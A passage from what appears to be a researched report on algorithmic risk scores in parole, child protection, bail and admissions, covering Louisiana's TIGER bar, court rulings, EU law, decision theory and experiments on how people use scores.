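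The county sets these cut-offs itself and has changed them. It introduced the low-risk message in November 2018 for households where every child was at least 12, and lowered that age to 7 in October 2019. A default can also leave staff considerable discretion, as in Allegheny, where they have overridden many high-risk flags.

Since 2017, a New York regulation has required the parole board to explain any refusal of release that departs from the prisoner's risk and needs scores. The board must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to that person. It does not have to give such an explanation when it releases someone with a high score, so the rule helps prisoners whose scores are good. That help is limited because state law also lets the board refuse parole on the ground that release would make light of a serious crime. Commissioners can therefore refuse release without disputing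 a score that shows the prisoner is unlikely to reoffend.

Michigan limits the parole board's reasons for departing from a prisoner's score. The state's parole guidelines assign points for factors such as the offence, criminal record, prison conduct, age and a statistical estimate of risk. The total places each prisoner in a group with a high, average or low "probability of parole", which refers to the expected decision, not the chance of reoffending. By statute, the board may deny parole to someone in the high group, or grant it to someone in the low group, only for substantial and compelling objective reasons, which it must give in writing.

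In Michigan, a 2018 amendment added a closed list of reasons for denying parole to a prisoner whose score favours release. The list includes a threat to harm someone after release and a refusal to take part in a programme meant to reduce risk. It does not include a general feeling that the prisoner has not served long enough. The score is therefore close to binding when it favours the prisoner.

### Louisiana's automatic bar

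Louisiana's parole risk score is binding when it counts against the prisoner. In a special session on crime in early 2024, the legislature passed two laws that changed parole. The first ended parole for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024, with a few exceptions, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024). The second tightened the parole rules for people in prison for earlier offences. The risk score matters mainly to this group, which will shrink as people leave prison.

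The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists the conditions in the second law. Every member of the panel must vote for release. The prisoner must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence and completed 100 hours of pre-release classes, if the prison offers them, and any applicable drug or alcohol treatment. The prisoner must also have completed a literacy, education or job-skills course or earned a high-school equivalency certificate. An approved risk assessment must have rated the prisoner low-risk.

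A prisoner can work towards the other conditions, but the TIGER score depends mostly on the prisoner's past. Before the change, prisoners appear to have needed a low-risk rating only for parole by majority vote, and a panel could release a higher-risk prisoner if all its members agreed.

Louisiana's statute makes a low risk rating a condition of granting parole, but the prison department applies that condition earlier, when it decides who may have a hearing. The parole board cannot waive the requirement. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) gives the board no authority over when a prisoner becomes eligible.

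Calvin Alexander was due for a parole hearing in September 2024, more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had taken anger-management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. ProPublica, which reported his case with Verite News in April 2025, found that past parole violations weigh heavily in the score. Alexander had violated parole after a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out past curfew.

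About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though other rules already kept some of them from parole. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large groups of prisoners.

Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, said its purpose was to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them counselling, therapy and job training. A federal programme to reduce prison populations paid for the work. If Nordyke's description is right, the 2024 law reversed the tool's purpose, because a high rating that was meant to get a prisoner help now rules out release.

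The score already played some part in parole decisions before 2024. In a 2021 article, LSU said that it guided decisions about who should be released, and described a man who left Angola prison after 44 years partly because his score was low. Ed Shihadeh, the other creator, complained that the previous tool had rated most people medium-risk, so almost nobody got out. In 2024, the board lost the power to overrule an unfavourable rating.

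Despite the bar, some prisoners with a high rating leave before their full sentence ends. They have earned "good time", a reduction for good behaviour, and the state must release them on a fixed date whatever their score. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a new effort to review these prisoners and set conditions for their supervision. For them, a high score delays release and prevents the board from judging whether they are ready.

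### Why releases fell

Louisiana's parole board released 185 people on parole in 2024 and 2025, Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to ProPublica's January 2026 analysis of board data. The 2023 figures below come from Axios' *Louisiana eliminates parole and reduces "good time" early release* (2024), and the later ones from the board's 2025 report.

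| Year | Hearings | Paroles granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 790 | 387 | 49% |
| 2024 | 343 | 71 | 21% |
| 2025 | 391 | 114 | 29% |

(The board's figures add up to 734 hearings for the last two years. ProPublica counted 714.)

The risk score, which can prevent a parole hearing, explains only part of the drop in hearings. The board told ProPublica that it had cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024. That count leaves out people who never got a hearing date. Hearings were also scarce earlier in 2024 because new board members needed training. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that hearings resumed on 20 March. If the board held none before then, the 2023 pace implies that the gap accounts for about 170 of the 447 hearings lost that year. The gap cannot explain why the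 2025 total was almost as low.

The board's director, Francis Abbott, also cites older causes. A 2017 law made many people convicted of non-violent crimes eligible for parole, so hearings surged until fewer of these prisoners were left. The share of prisoners convicted of violent crimes rose from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025, so the board sees harder cases. The 2024 law also lengthened the required period of clean conduct from one year to three, which would have cut hearings even without the score.

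The share of applicants who win parole also fell, but the score is unlikely to be the cause. Excluding everyone with a moderate or high risk rating should leave safer applicants and so raise the share the board approves. The unanimity rule and the new members are more plausible explanations. Landry appointed five of the seven members, and two of those five voted for release in about 21% of their cases, roughly half the rate of the board's chair.

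In July 2025 one of those two, Steve Prator, cast the only vote against parole for Tyrone Charles, who had served 30 years for an armed robbery he committed at 20. Under the old law, a majority vote could be enough in some cases. People who are refused parole also wait longer for another hearing now. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.4.1*, most people convicted of violent or sexual offences must wait five years, and some first offenders three.

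The effect on the prison population is even harder to attribute to any one change. James Austin, a corrections expert, told ProPublica that recent changes would nearly double the population in six years, from about 28,000 to 55,800. Those changes include a separate cut in good time, the time prisoners can earn off their sentences. Axios reports that good time is now capped at 15% of a sentence, whereas prisoners could previously earn 13 days for every seven served. By January 2026 the population had grown by about 1,700. Lawmakers have since passed an $816.8 million corrections budget for the 2027 fiscal year (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*).

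### The state's defence and the constitutional question

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the second law, said it would make parole more efficient. He told a committee that the most deserving prisoners had to wait because the board received so many hopeless applications. A fixed cut-off would reduce applications, but ProPublica found that the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Landry mainly argued that early release insults victims and returns dangerous people to the streets. The board's leaders say the changes protect the public and reflect the will of the state's citizens.

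The board also reports that about 23% of the people it paroled returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that rate among all released prisoners. It takes this as evidence that careful review works. Opponents use similar figures to argue that parole was already safe. The board chose people it thought would stay out of trouble, so the gap does not show that parole itself prevents crime. It also does not show that the new cut-off improves on those choices, because the people in the figures left prison under the old rules.

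Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law may breach the US Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, including laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago argued that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so taking it away because of a score the prisoner cannot lower makes the sentence harsher. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court required prisoners making such a challenge to show a significant risk that a change in parole rules will lengthen their time served.

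A Texas case gives the argument some support. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* reports a decision by the federal appeals court that covers both Texas and Louisiana. When the prisoner committed his crime, a simple majority of a parole panel could release him. Texas later required two-thirds of the whole board. The court held that applying the new rule to older crimes may breach the ban on ex post facto laws. Louisiana's rule goes further for someone like Alexander, because it takes away the hearing. The state could answer that parole was always at the board's discretion, and that the board might have refused the same people anyway.

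### Courts and statutes on human involvement

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerns sentencing. Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS score whose formula was a trade secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also justify the sentence with reasons independent of the score. That standard would not allow Louisiana's use of TIGER, but the ruling covers only sentencing in Wisconsin.

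The court also required written warnings in every pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The warnings, quoted in *Requirement 3* by the non-profit Partnership on AI, must tell judges that the company keeps its weighting secret, that nobody had yet tested the tool on a Wisconsin population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it wrongly rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant checking as populations change. Partnership on AI doubts that the warnings are enough, because judges may stop noticing a paragraph they see in every report and the warnings do not tell them how much less weight to give the score.

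Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, challenged five psychological and risk-assessment tools because the prison service had not established that they worked for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known of the concern for years without doing the research to address it. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The ruling shows that a law can require an agency to have evidence about a score even when a person makes the final decision.

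Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are needed for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent or authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

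A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and the company argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to answer for the automated part.

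The same reasoning could apply to a college that nearly always follows a vendor's score. It would not apply directly to parole, because a separate EU directive covers criminal justice. That directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for people who build and use "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for deciding college admissions or assessing the risk of reoffending. Under Article 14, the system's design must let a person understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the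 European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime, though it allows tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity.

### Whether oversight rules protect people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies from several countries. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that staff be able to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rely on people to spot and correct bad recommendations. Green found little experimental evidence that people can do this. In experiments, they often fail to tell good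 advice from bad and sometimes make the results worse.

Green's larger objection is about responsibility. A promise that a person will decide can make it acceptable to buy a tool that nobody would trust to act alone. If the tool then makes a serious mistake, the agency can blame the caseworker who failed to catch it, although managers chose the tool, set the cut-off and decided how many cases each caseworker would handle. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review before they start using the algorithm.

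The main reply is that staff have sometimes corrected errors. When a technical fault produced wrong scores in Allegheny, screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. In 2021, Louisiana's parole board used its discretion and voted unanimously to release Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked at the hearing whether the instrument might be wrong. Nearly four years later, Allen was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

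One success does not prove the rating wrong, since many people with a moderate rating never reoffend. But it does show that the 2024 law removed a chance for someone to raise facts that TIGER leaves out. Green's proposal would keep that chance. He wants evidence that the people in charge can do the job, which is a stronger demand than requiring them to be present. Louisiana's earlier experience gives his view some support. Former parole board members told ProPublica that, years before the law required it, some of their colleagues refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score.

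## Theory: why a forecast does not settle a decision

### Risk and the benefit of acting

A risk score gives a screener an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. Whether to investigate also depends on how far an investigation would lower that likelihood, how bad the outcome would be, and what the investigation would cost the family and the county. The agency should act when

w × (r₀ − r₁) > c

Here r₀ is the probability of harm if the agency does nothing, and r₁ is the probability if it acts. The weight w measures how bad the harm is, and c measures the drawbacks of acting, in the same units. A typical risk score estimates r₀, but the rule depends on the difference between r₀ and r₁.

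Suppose an investigation would cut family A's risk of serious harm from 40% to 38%, perhaps because the parents have already had every service the county offers. It would cut family B's risk from 15% to 5%. A screener with time for one investigation would choose A based on the risk score, but investigating B would reduce risk more. Investigating 1,000 families like A would prevent 20 cases of serious harm, and investigating 1,000 like B would prevent 100. If the county values preventing one such case at 20 times the cost of an investigation, the expected benefit of investigating is 0.4 times the cost for A and twice the cost for B.

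The score would pick the right family if an investigation reduced every family's risk by the same proportion. If it halved both risks, A's would fall by 20 percentage points and B's by 7.5. So the score's usefulness for choosing cases depends on whether the people at highest risk are also the ones action helps most.

Medicine has a simpler rule based on risk alone. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. A doctor must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively, without knowing whether the patient is ill. If treatment does G units of good to an ill patient and H units of harm to a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness exceeds H / (G + H). If G is nine times H, the threshold is 10%.

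This derivation assumes that treatment changes only how much damage the illness does, not whether the patient has it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar example from earlier work. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. But agencies and colleges use investigations, scholarships and prison terms to change what happens.

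Parole comes closest to the umbrella example. While a prisoner stays in prison, r₁ is near zero, so the risk score is a fair guide to the short-run benefit. But most prisoners are eventually released, and extra time in prison may raise or lower their risk afterwards. In college admissions, a scholarship is largely wasted on a student who was 90% likely to enrol without it, so colleges that set awards by formula try to estimate how much an award would change that likelihood. Allegheny's score is a poor match for the rule because it estimates the chance of removal if the county does investigate.

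In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) divide defendants awaiting trial into four groups, according to whether they would be rearrested with and without cash bail. "Safe" defendants would avoid rearrest either way, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way. Bail would prevent the rearrest of the "preventable" group and cause the rearrest of the "backlash" group. The risk of rearrest without bail is the preventable share plus the hopeless share, while the benefit of bail is the preventable share minus the backlash share. If bail lowers the rearrest rate from 40% to 38%, it could therefore be preventing two rearrests per 100 defendants and causing none, or preventing ten and causing eight. An agency might reasonably judge those two cases differently.

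Evidence is mixed on whether interventions help higher-risk people more. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and sent those with high scores to compulsory employment services. The predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, supervision before trial seemed to prevent somewhat more missed court dates among riskier defendants. The estimated effect also differed considerably by race, so a single risk threshold would not have identified the people whom supervision helped most.

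An agency may still have good reasons to choose cases by risk. Child-protection agencies have a duty to respond when a child may be in danger, even if they are unsure they can help, and many people think that those in greatest need should come first. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same family both with and without an investigation.

### Proxy outcomes and missing outcomes

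Using a proxy outcome adds an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose 30% of the people on parole in each of two districts commit a crime, and police arrest half of the offenders in the first district and a third in the second. The arrest rates are 15% and 10%. A model that accurately predicts arrest will rate people in the first district as riskier, although both groups commit crimes at the same rate. Testing the model on new cases will not reveal the mistake, because the test data also record arrests instead of crimes.

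In child protection, a proxy for harm such as removal from the home partly measures the agency's own behaviour. A model that predicted removals perfectly would also predict the ones that caseworkers and judges should not have ordered. It might also give the same score to a child at risk because of poverty and a child at risk of violence, although money could solve the first family's problem. In college admissions, even enrolment does not measure whether the student will do well at the college or graduate.

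A different problem is selective labels, the gaps that earlier decisions leave in the records. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where the court never learns whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have returned for trial.

For instance, suppose 100 prisoners have identical records. A parole board meets them all and releases the 40 who have a stable home to go to, a fact the records omit. Of those 40, 20% reoffend. If 50% of the other 60 would have reoffended if released, the true risk for someone with this record is 38%, but a model fitted to the people released will estimate it at 20%. A college also lacks outcomes for the applicants it rejected, because they never had the chance to enrol.

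Past decisions can also distort the outcomes that agencies do observe. If services kept a family safe, the records show a family with many problems and no later harm, and a model may learn that such families are low-risk. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) tested this on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that staff had screened out, which show what happens without an investigation. Both models predicted whether there would be another report within six months.

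The researchers checked how each model would have treated the calls that led to a child's placement outside the home. If the county screened in half of all calls, the model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly 50% of these serious cases, and the other model 27%. The second approach depends on the assumption that the records contain everything that affected both the screener's decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable for a hotline but acknowledge that nobody can test it.

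Another remedy is to use differences between decision-makers. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict one would have jailed, and researchers can see what those people did. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this approach for bail. The approach cannot help with defendants whom every judge would jail.

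### Aims outside the model

Decision-makers usually care about more than the outcome the model predicts. A parole board may refuse to release a low-risk prisoner because its members think the crime deserves more punishment. This helps explain why Pennsylvania's board members found it hard to accept that the original crime added nothing useful to the forecast. A child-protection agency may worry about investigating Black families more often than white families with similar problems. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care more about violent crimes than about other arrests.

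For colleges, the value of admitting one student also depends on who else is coming. An orchestra that needs one oboist gains little from a fourth, however likely each is to enrol. The decision rule above treats every case separately, so a college would have to apply it to whole incoming classes.

These aims also make disagreement with a score hard to interpret. A researcher who counts only rearrests will record a parole board's refusal to release a low-risk prisoner as a mistake, even though the board may have understood the risk and decided on other grounds. Those grounds may be bad, but better forecasts will not change them.

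### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also alter the event it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. If a college stops writing to applicants with a low predicted chance of enrolling, fewer of them will enrol, and the forecast will look right. A forecast can also help prevent the event it predicts. Drivers avoid a road when an app predicts heavy traffic, and a family that gets effective help because of a high score may never experience the predicted harm.

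The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and others showed that an accurate forecast can still exist. On a graph of the event's resulting rate against its published probability, with both axes running from 0 to 1, a continuous curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point, the forecast equals the rate it produces. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts even if the curve has jumps.

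Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can be useless or harmful. Suppose 20% of families in a group would otherwise have a child removed, but a published forecast of 35% leads officials to watch them so closely that 35% lose a child. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, even though it caused 15 of every 35 removals. Allegheny limits this danger by hiding the score from investigators, but the score can still affect whether an investigation happens.

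### When a person can improve on the score

A person can improve on a score by knowing something relevant that it leaves out. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) explains why this extra knowledge is necessary. If people and formulas must use the same recorded data and are judged by their average success, the best possible method is always a statistical rule, and a person can at most equal it.

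Extra knowledge also has to outweigh the errors the person adds. Write the outcome as s + u + e, where s is the score's prediction, u is the part a caseworker could learn from a conversation, and e is the part nobody can know in advance. Assume that u and e average zero and are unrelated. The score's average squared error is then Var(u) + Var(e), where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity varies. A caseworker who adjusts the score by u, plus some random noise n and a constant bias b, has an average squared error of Var(n) + b² + Var(e). The caseworker therefore predicts better only if

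Var(n) + b² < Var(u)

If the caseworker's extra knowledge typically shifts the risk by 5 percentage points, Var(u) is 25. Noise of 8 points has a variance of 64, so the caseworker's adjustments make the predictions worse, even though the knowledge behind them is real. A caseworker with noise of only 4 points who also rates every family 4 points too high still does worse than the score, because the noise variance (16) plus the squared bias (16) is 32, which is more than 25.

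The noisy caseworker could do better by making smaller adjustments. The best weight is Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(n)), or about 0.28 in this example. Moving the score by only 28% of the caseworker's first instinct would reduce this part of the error from 25 to 18. So a person can benefit from quite unreliable information by giving it little enough weight.

Better predictions matter only when they change a decision. Dominitz and Manski point out that an error does no damage if the estimate and the true probability fall on the same side of the decision threshold. Suppose an agency's default is the better choice in 800 of 1,000 cases. A screener overrides it in 40 cases on good information and is right in 35 of them, a net gain of 30 correct decisions. The screener also overrides it in 100 cases on hunches unrelated to whether the default is wrong. About 20 of those overrides will be right and 80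 wrong, a net loss of 60. Together, the overrides produce about 30 fewer correct decisions than following the default in every case.

Counting decisions this way treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a right override gains G and a wrong one loses L, overrides help overall when the share that are right is greater than L / (G + L). A screener who sometimes finds a child in grave danger could do good overall even if most of the screener's overrides lead to unnecessary investigations.

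People can also use overrides to direct help to those who would benefit most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has one place to offer and two households that want it. The default gives the place to the needier household. If need is unrelated to benefit, the other household would gain more half the time. A caseworker with a limited number of overrides should use one only when the gain from overriding the default exceeds the expected value of saving the override for later. The model assumes the caseworker can see each household's gain exactly, so its estimate of the value of discretion leaves out errors in judging those gains.

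### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that these problems are serious enough to make a whole class of systems suspect. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about those people based on the predictions. They examined eight systems in detail, including COMPAS, Allegheny's screening tool and a model that predicts which students will drop out.

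"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections. Four were described above: good predictions may not lead to good decisions, proxies miss what people care about, training data differ from the cases a model is used on, and social outcomes are hard to predict. The other three are that errors fall unequally on different groups, people cannot effectively challenge their scores, and people change their behaviour to get better scores. COMPAS, for example, asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and a defendant can easily guess the safer answer. In Allegheny, a hostile neighbour could raise a family's score by calling in reports about them.

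Wang and colleagues found full or partial evidence for every objection in every system. They argue that the problems come from the basic steps of building such a model, so technical fixes cannot remove them all without giving up what made the system attractive. For instance, explaining scores and hearing appeals uses up the staff time that the software was supposed to save. They conclude that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the agency must justify it before using it, and critics should not have to prove harm each time.

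The presumption is stronger when a government makes the decision, the stakes are high and the person has no alternative. It is therefore stronger for parole and child protection than for a college's choice of whom to send a brochure. The argument also applies more strongly when the prediction determines the decision, as in Louisiana's automatic bar, than when staff treat a score as one fact among many.

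Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives. An agency could study the effects of its actions directly, expand a scarce service so that fewer people compete for it, or use simple categories that the public can debate, as American states did for early COVID-19 vaccines. A college could hold a lottery among applicants who meet its standard. Wang and colleagues accept that a lottery would not suit bail, and the same objection applies to a hotline report about a child in danger.

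### The comparison with current practice

The main reply is that unaided judgement has many of the same faults. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reviews evidence that judges are inconsistent, make predictable mistakes and treat racial groups differently. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after LSU's football team lost unexpectedly. Judges' aims are also hard to measure, and judges rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided differently.

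Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the failures of algorithms on poor design, and argue that a bad algorithm is easier to correct than a biased judge. An agency can rerun a model on old cases, find the input that causes a problem and change it. This answers the objections about bias and noise better than the objection about benefit, because even a carefully built model of rearrest does not estimate the effect of prison or supervision.

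On this view, the fair comparison is between decisions made with the score and decisions made without it. Liu and colleagues call what an agency would otherwise do the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is usually a mix of fixed categories and staff discretion. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions and estimated that following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by 42% without more crime. They also found that judges seemed to respond to noise as if it were useful information. But the simulation replaced the judges' decisions with the algorithm's, and a score that judges are free to ignore could achieve much less.

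Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They disagree with the defenders mainly about who must provide the evidence and which alternatives the system should be compared with. A risk score that outperforms the average judge would pass the comparison with current practice, but Wang and colleagues would also ask whether the agency could have spent the money on something better, such as reminding defendants of their court dates.

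## Laboratory and vignette experiments

Vignette experiments test what people do when a score is only advice, which the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues could not show. Participants read short written cases, called vignettes, and either predict what the person described will do or decide how to treat them. The researchers randomly choose which participants see a score. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the score or the way it appears on the screen.

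### Predictions with and without a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read profiles of 25 American defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates. One group also saw estimates from a model with an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of tools the courts use.

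Each estimate's score was 1 minus its squared error, so a perfect estimate scored 1. People without the model's estimates averaged 0.756, people with them averaged 0.786, and the model alone averaged 0.807. Seeing the model's estimates closed about three-fifths of the gap between unaided people and the model, but fewer than a quarter of the people who saw them did better than the model. The ten participants who said they copied the model did best, and the nine who said they ignored it did worst.

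Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The more confident they were in their own predictions, the less accurate they tended to be, and their ratings of the model were unrelated to how well it had done on the cases they saw. Accuracy was hard to judge because they saw few cases and never learned the outcomes, but parole commissioners seldom learn the outcomes either.

### How and when the score appears

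Later the same year, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* compared several ways of presenting a score. They had 1,156 people assess defendants and 732 assess the risk that loan applicants would fail to repay. The marks work as before, and the last row is a benchmark calculated from the share of cases that turned out badly.

| | Defendants | Loans |
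|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score shown, and outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% for everyone | 0.781 | 0.806 |

People who saw the score beside the case did slightly worse than they would have by always answering 30%. Much of the score's benefit may therefore have come from correcting people's idea of the base rate rather than from helping them distinguish between cases.

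Making an estimate before seeing the score worked best. Part of the reason seems to be practice, since these participants' first estimates were already better than those of people who never saw a score. Neither filling in the model's estimate as the default answer nor listing the facts that had raised or lowered it significantly improved on showing the number alone. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, also found that explanations did not improve the combined accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's predictions.

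Learning the outcomes made people's estimates worse. In the defendant cases, 43% of participants' first estimates matched the model's, but only about 26% of later ones did. Once participants had seen an outcome, they gave more answers near 0% and 100%, although the best estimate of a yes-or-no outcome is often a figure such as 30%. Even after seeing outcomes, participants could not tell how accurate the model was.

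Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, again tested whether it matters if people make their own prediction before seeing the model's. They asked 531 online participants to predict whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. Participants who guessed first gave final estimates that were closer to the model's, differing by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for those who saw its estimate immediately. This is the opposite of what one would expect from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Guessing first did not make yes-or-no predictions more accurate, and both groups were right between 57% and 58% of the time. The model was right about 66% of the time, and predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right 58% of the time.

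Douglas County tells its teams to discuss a report before opening the score. The two experiments suggest that this order does not reduce accuracy and may improve it slightly. The gain in accuracy for defendants in Green and Chen's experiment was only 0.008, and it would not have been significant under the much stricter test that Fogliato and colleagues used.

How much a score seems to influence people also depends on whether they are asked for a probability or a yes-or-no answer. After seeing the model's estimate, Fogliato and colleagues' participants moved their own probability 37% of the way towards it on average, but changed their yes-or-no answer in only 10% of cases. The two answers often conflicted, with participants predicting an arrest about a quarter of the time when they put its chance below 50%. In a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice changed 7% of predictions.

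The kind of question may also explain a well-known 2018 result. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that online participants predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the study's design probably produced this result, because participants learned after each case whether they had been right. This feedback can teach people the base rate, which helps with yes-or-no answers, but it made the probability estimates in Green and Chen's experiment too extreme.

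### Different responses to Black and white defendants

Green and Chen measured a score's influence by how far it moved people's estimates toward the model's. If people estimate 30% without the score and 42% with it, and the model's estimate is 50%, the score has moved them 12 of the 20 points, an influence of 0.6. In the first experiment, the influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants when the model's estimate was lower than people's own. When the model's estimate was higher, the score had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

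Participants also estimated a higher risk than the model did for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Here race itself had no significant effect once Green and Chen accounted for other facts in the profile. Participants added risk for details such as earlier convictions, which Black defendants had more of on average, even though the model had already counted those convictions.

The difference was larger in the second experiment. When the model's estimate was higher than people's, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Asking people for their own estimate first cut this gap from 0.38 to 0.07, which is a better reason to use that order than the small gain in accuracy.

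Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it. They used cases from one state, predicted a different outcome from Green and Chen, and included race as an input to their model, which Green and Chen did not. Any of these could explain the conflicting results, so it is unclear how common the racial difference is.

### How much risk counts in a decision

The experiments described so far asked participants for predictions, but decision-makers also have to weigh risk against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. A score could change their decisions by changing their estimates of the risk, or by leading them to give more weight to the same level of risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate these effects in an experiment with 2,140 online participants.

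Some participants estimated risks. Others decided whether to jail defendants before trial, or whether to refuse applicants a government loan for home improvements. Half of each group saw a model's estimates. Asking the second group about risk would have drawn their attention to it, so in place of their own estimates Green and Chen used the average estimate from participants in the first group who had seen the same information.

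The score made jailing depend more heavily on risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of jail by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The chance of jail fell by about 6 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and rose by about 9 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. Green and Chen estimated by simulation that this heavier weight on risk reduced jailing for both races, but more for white defendants, and so widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

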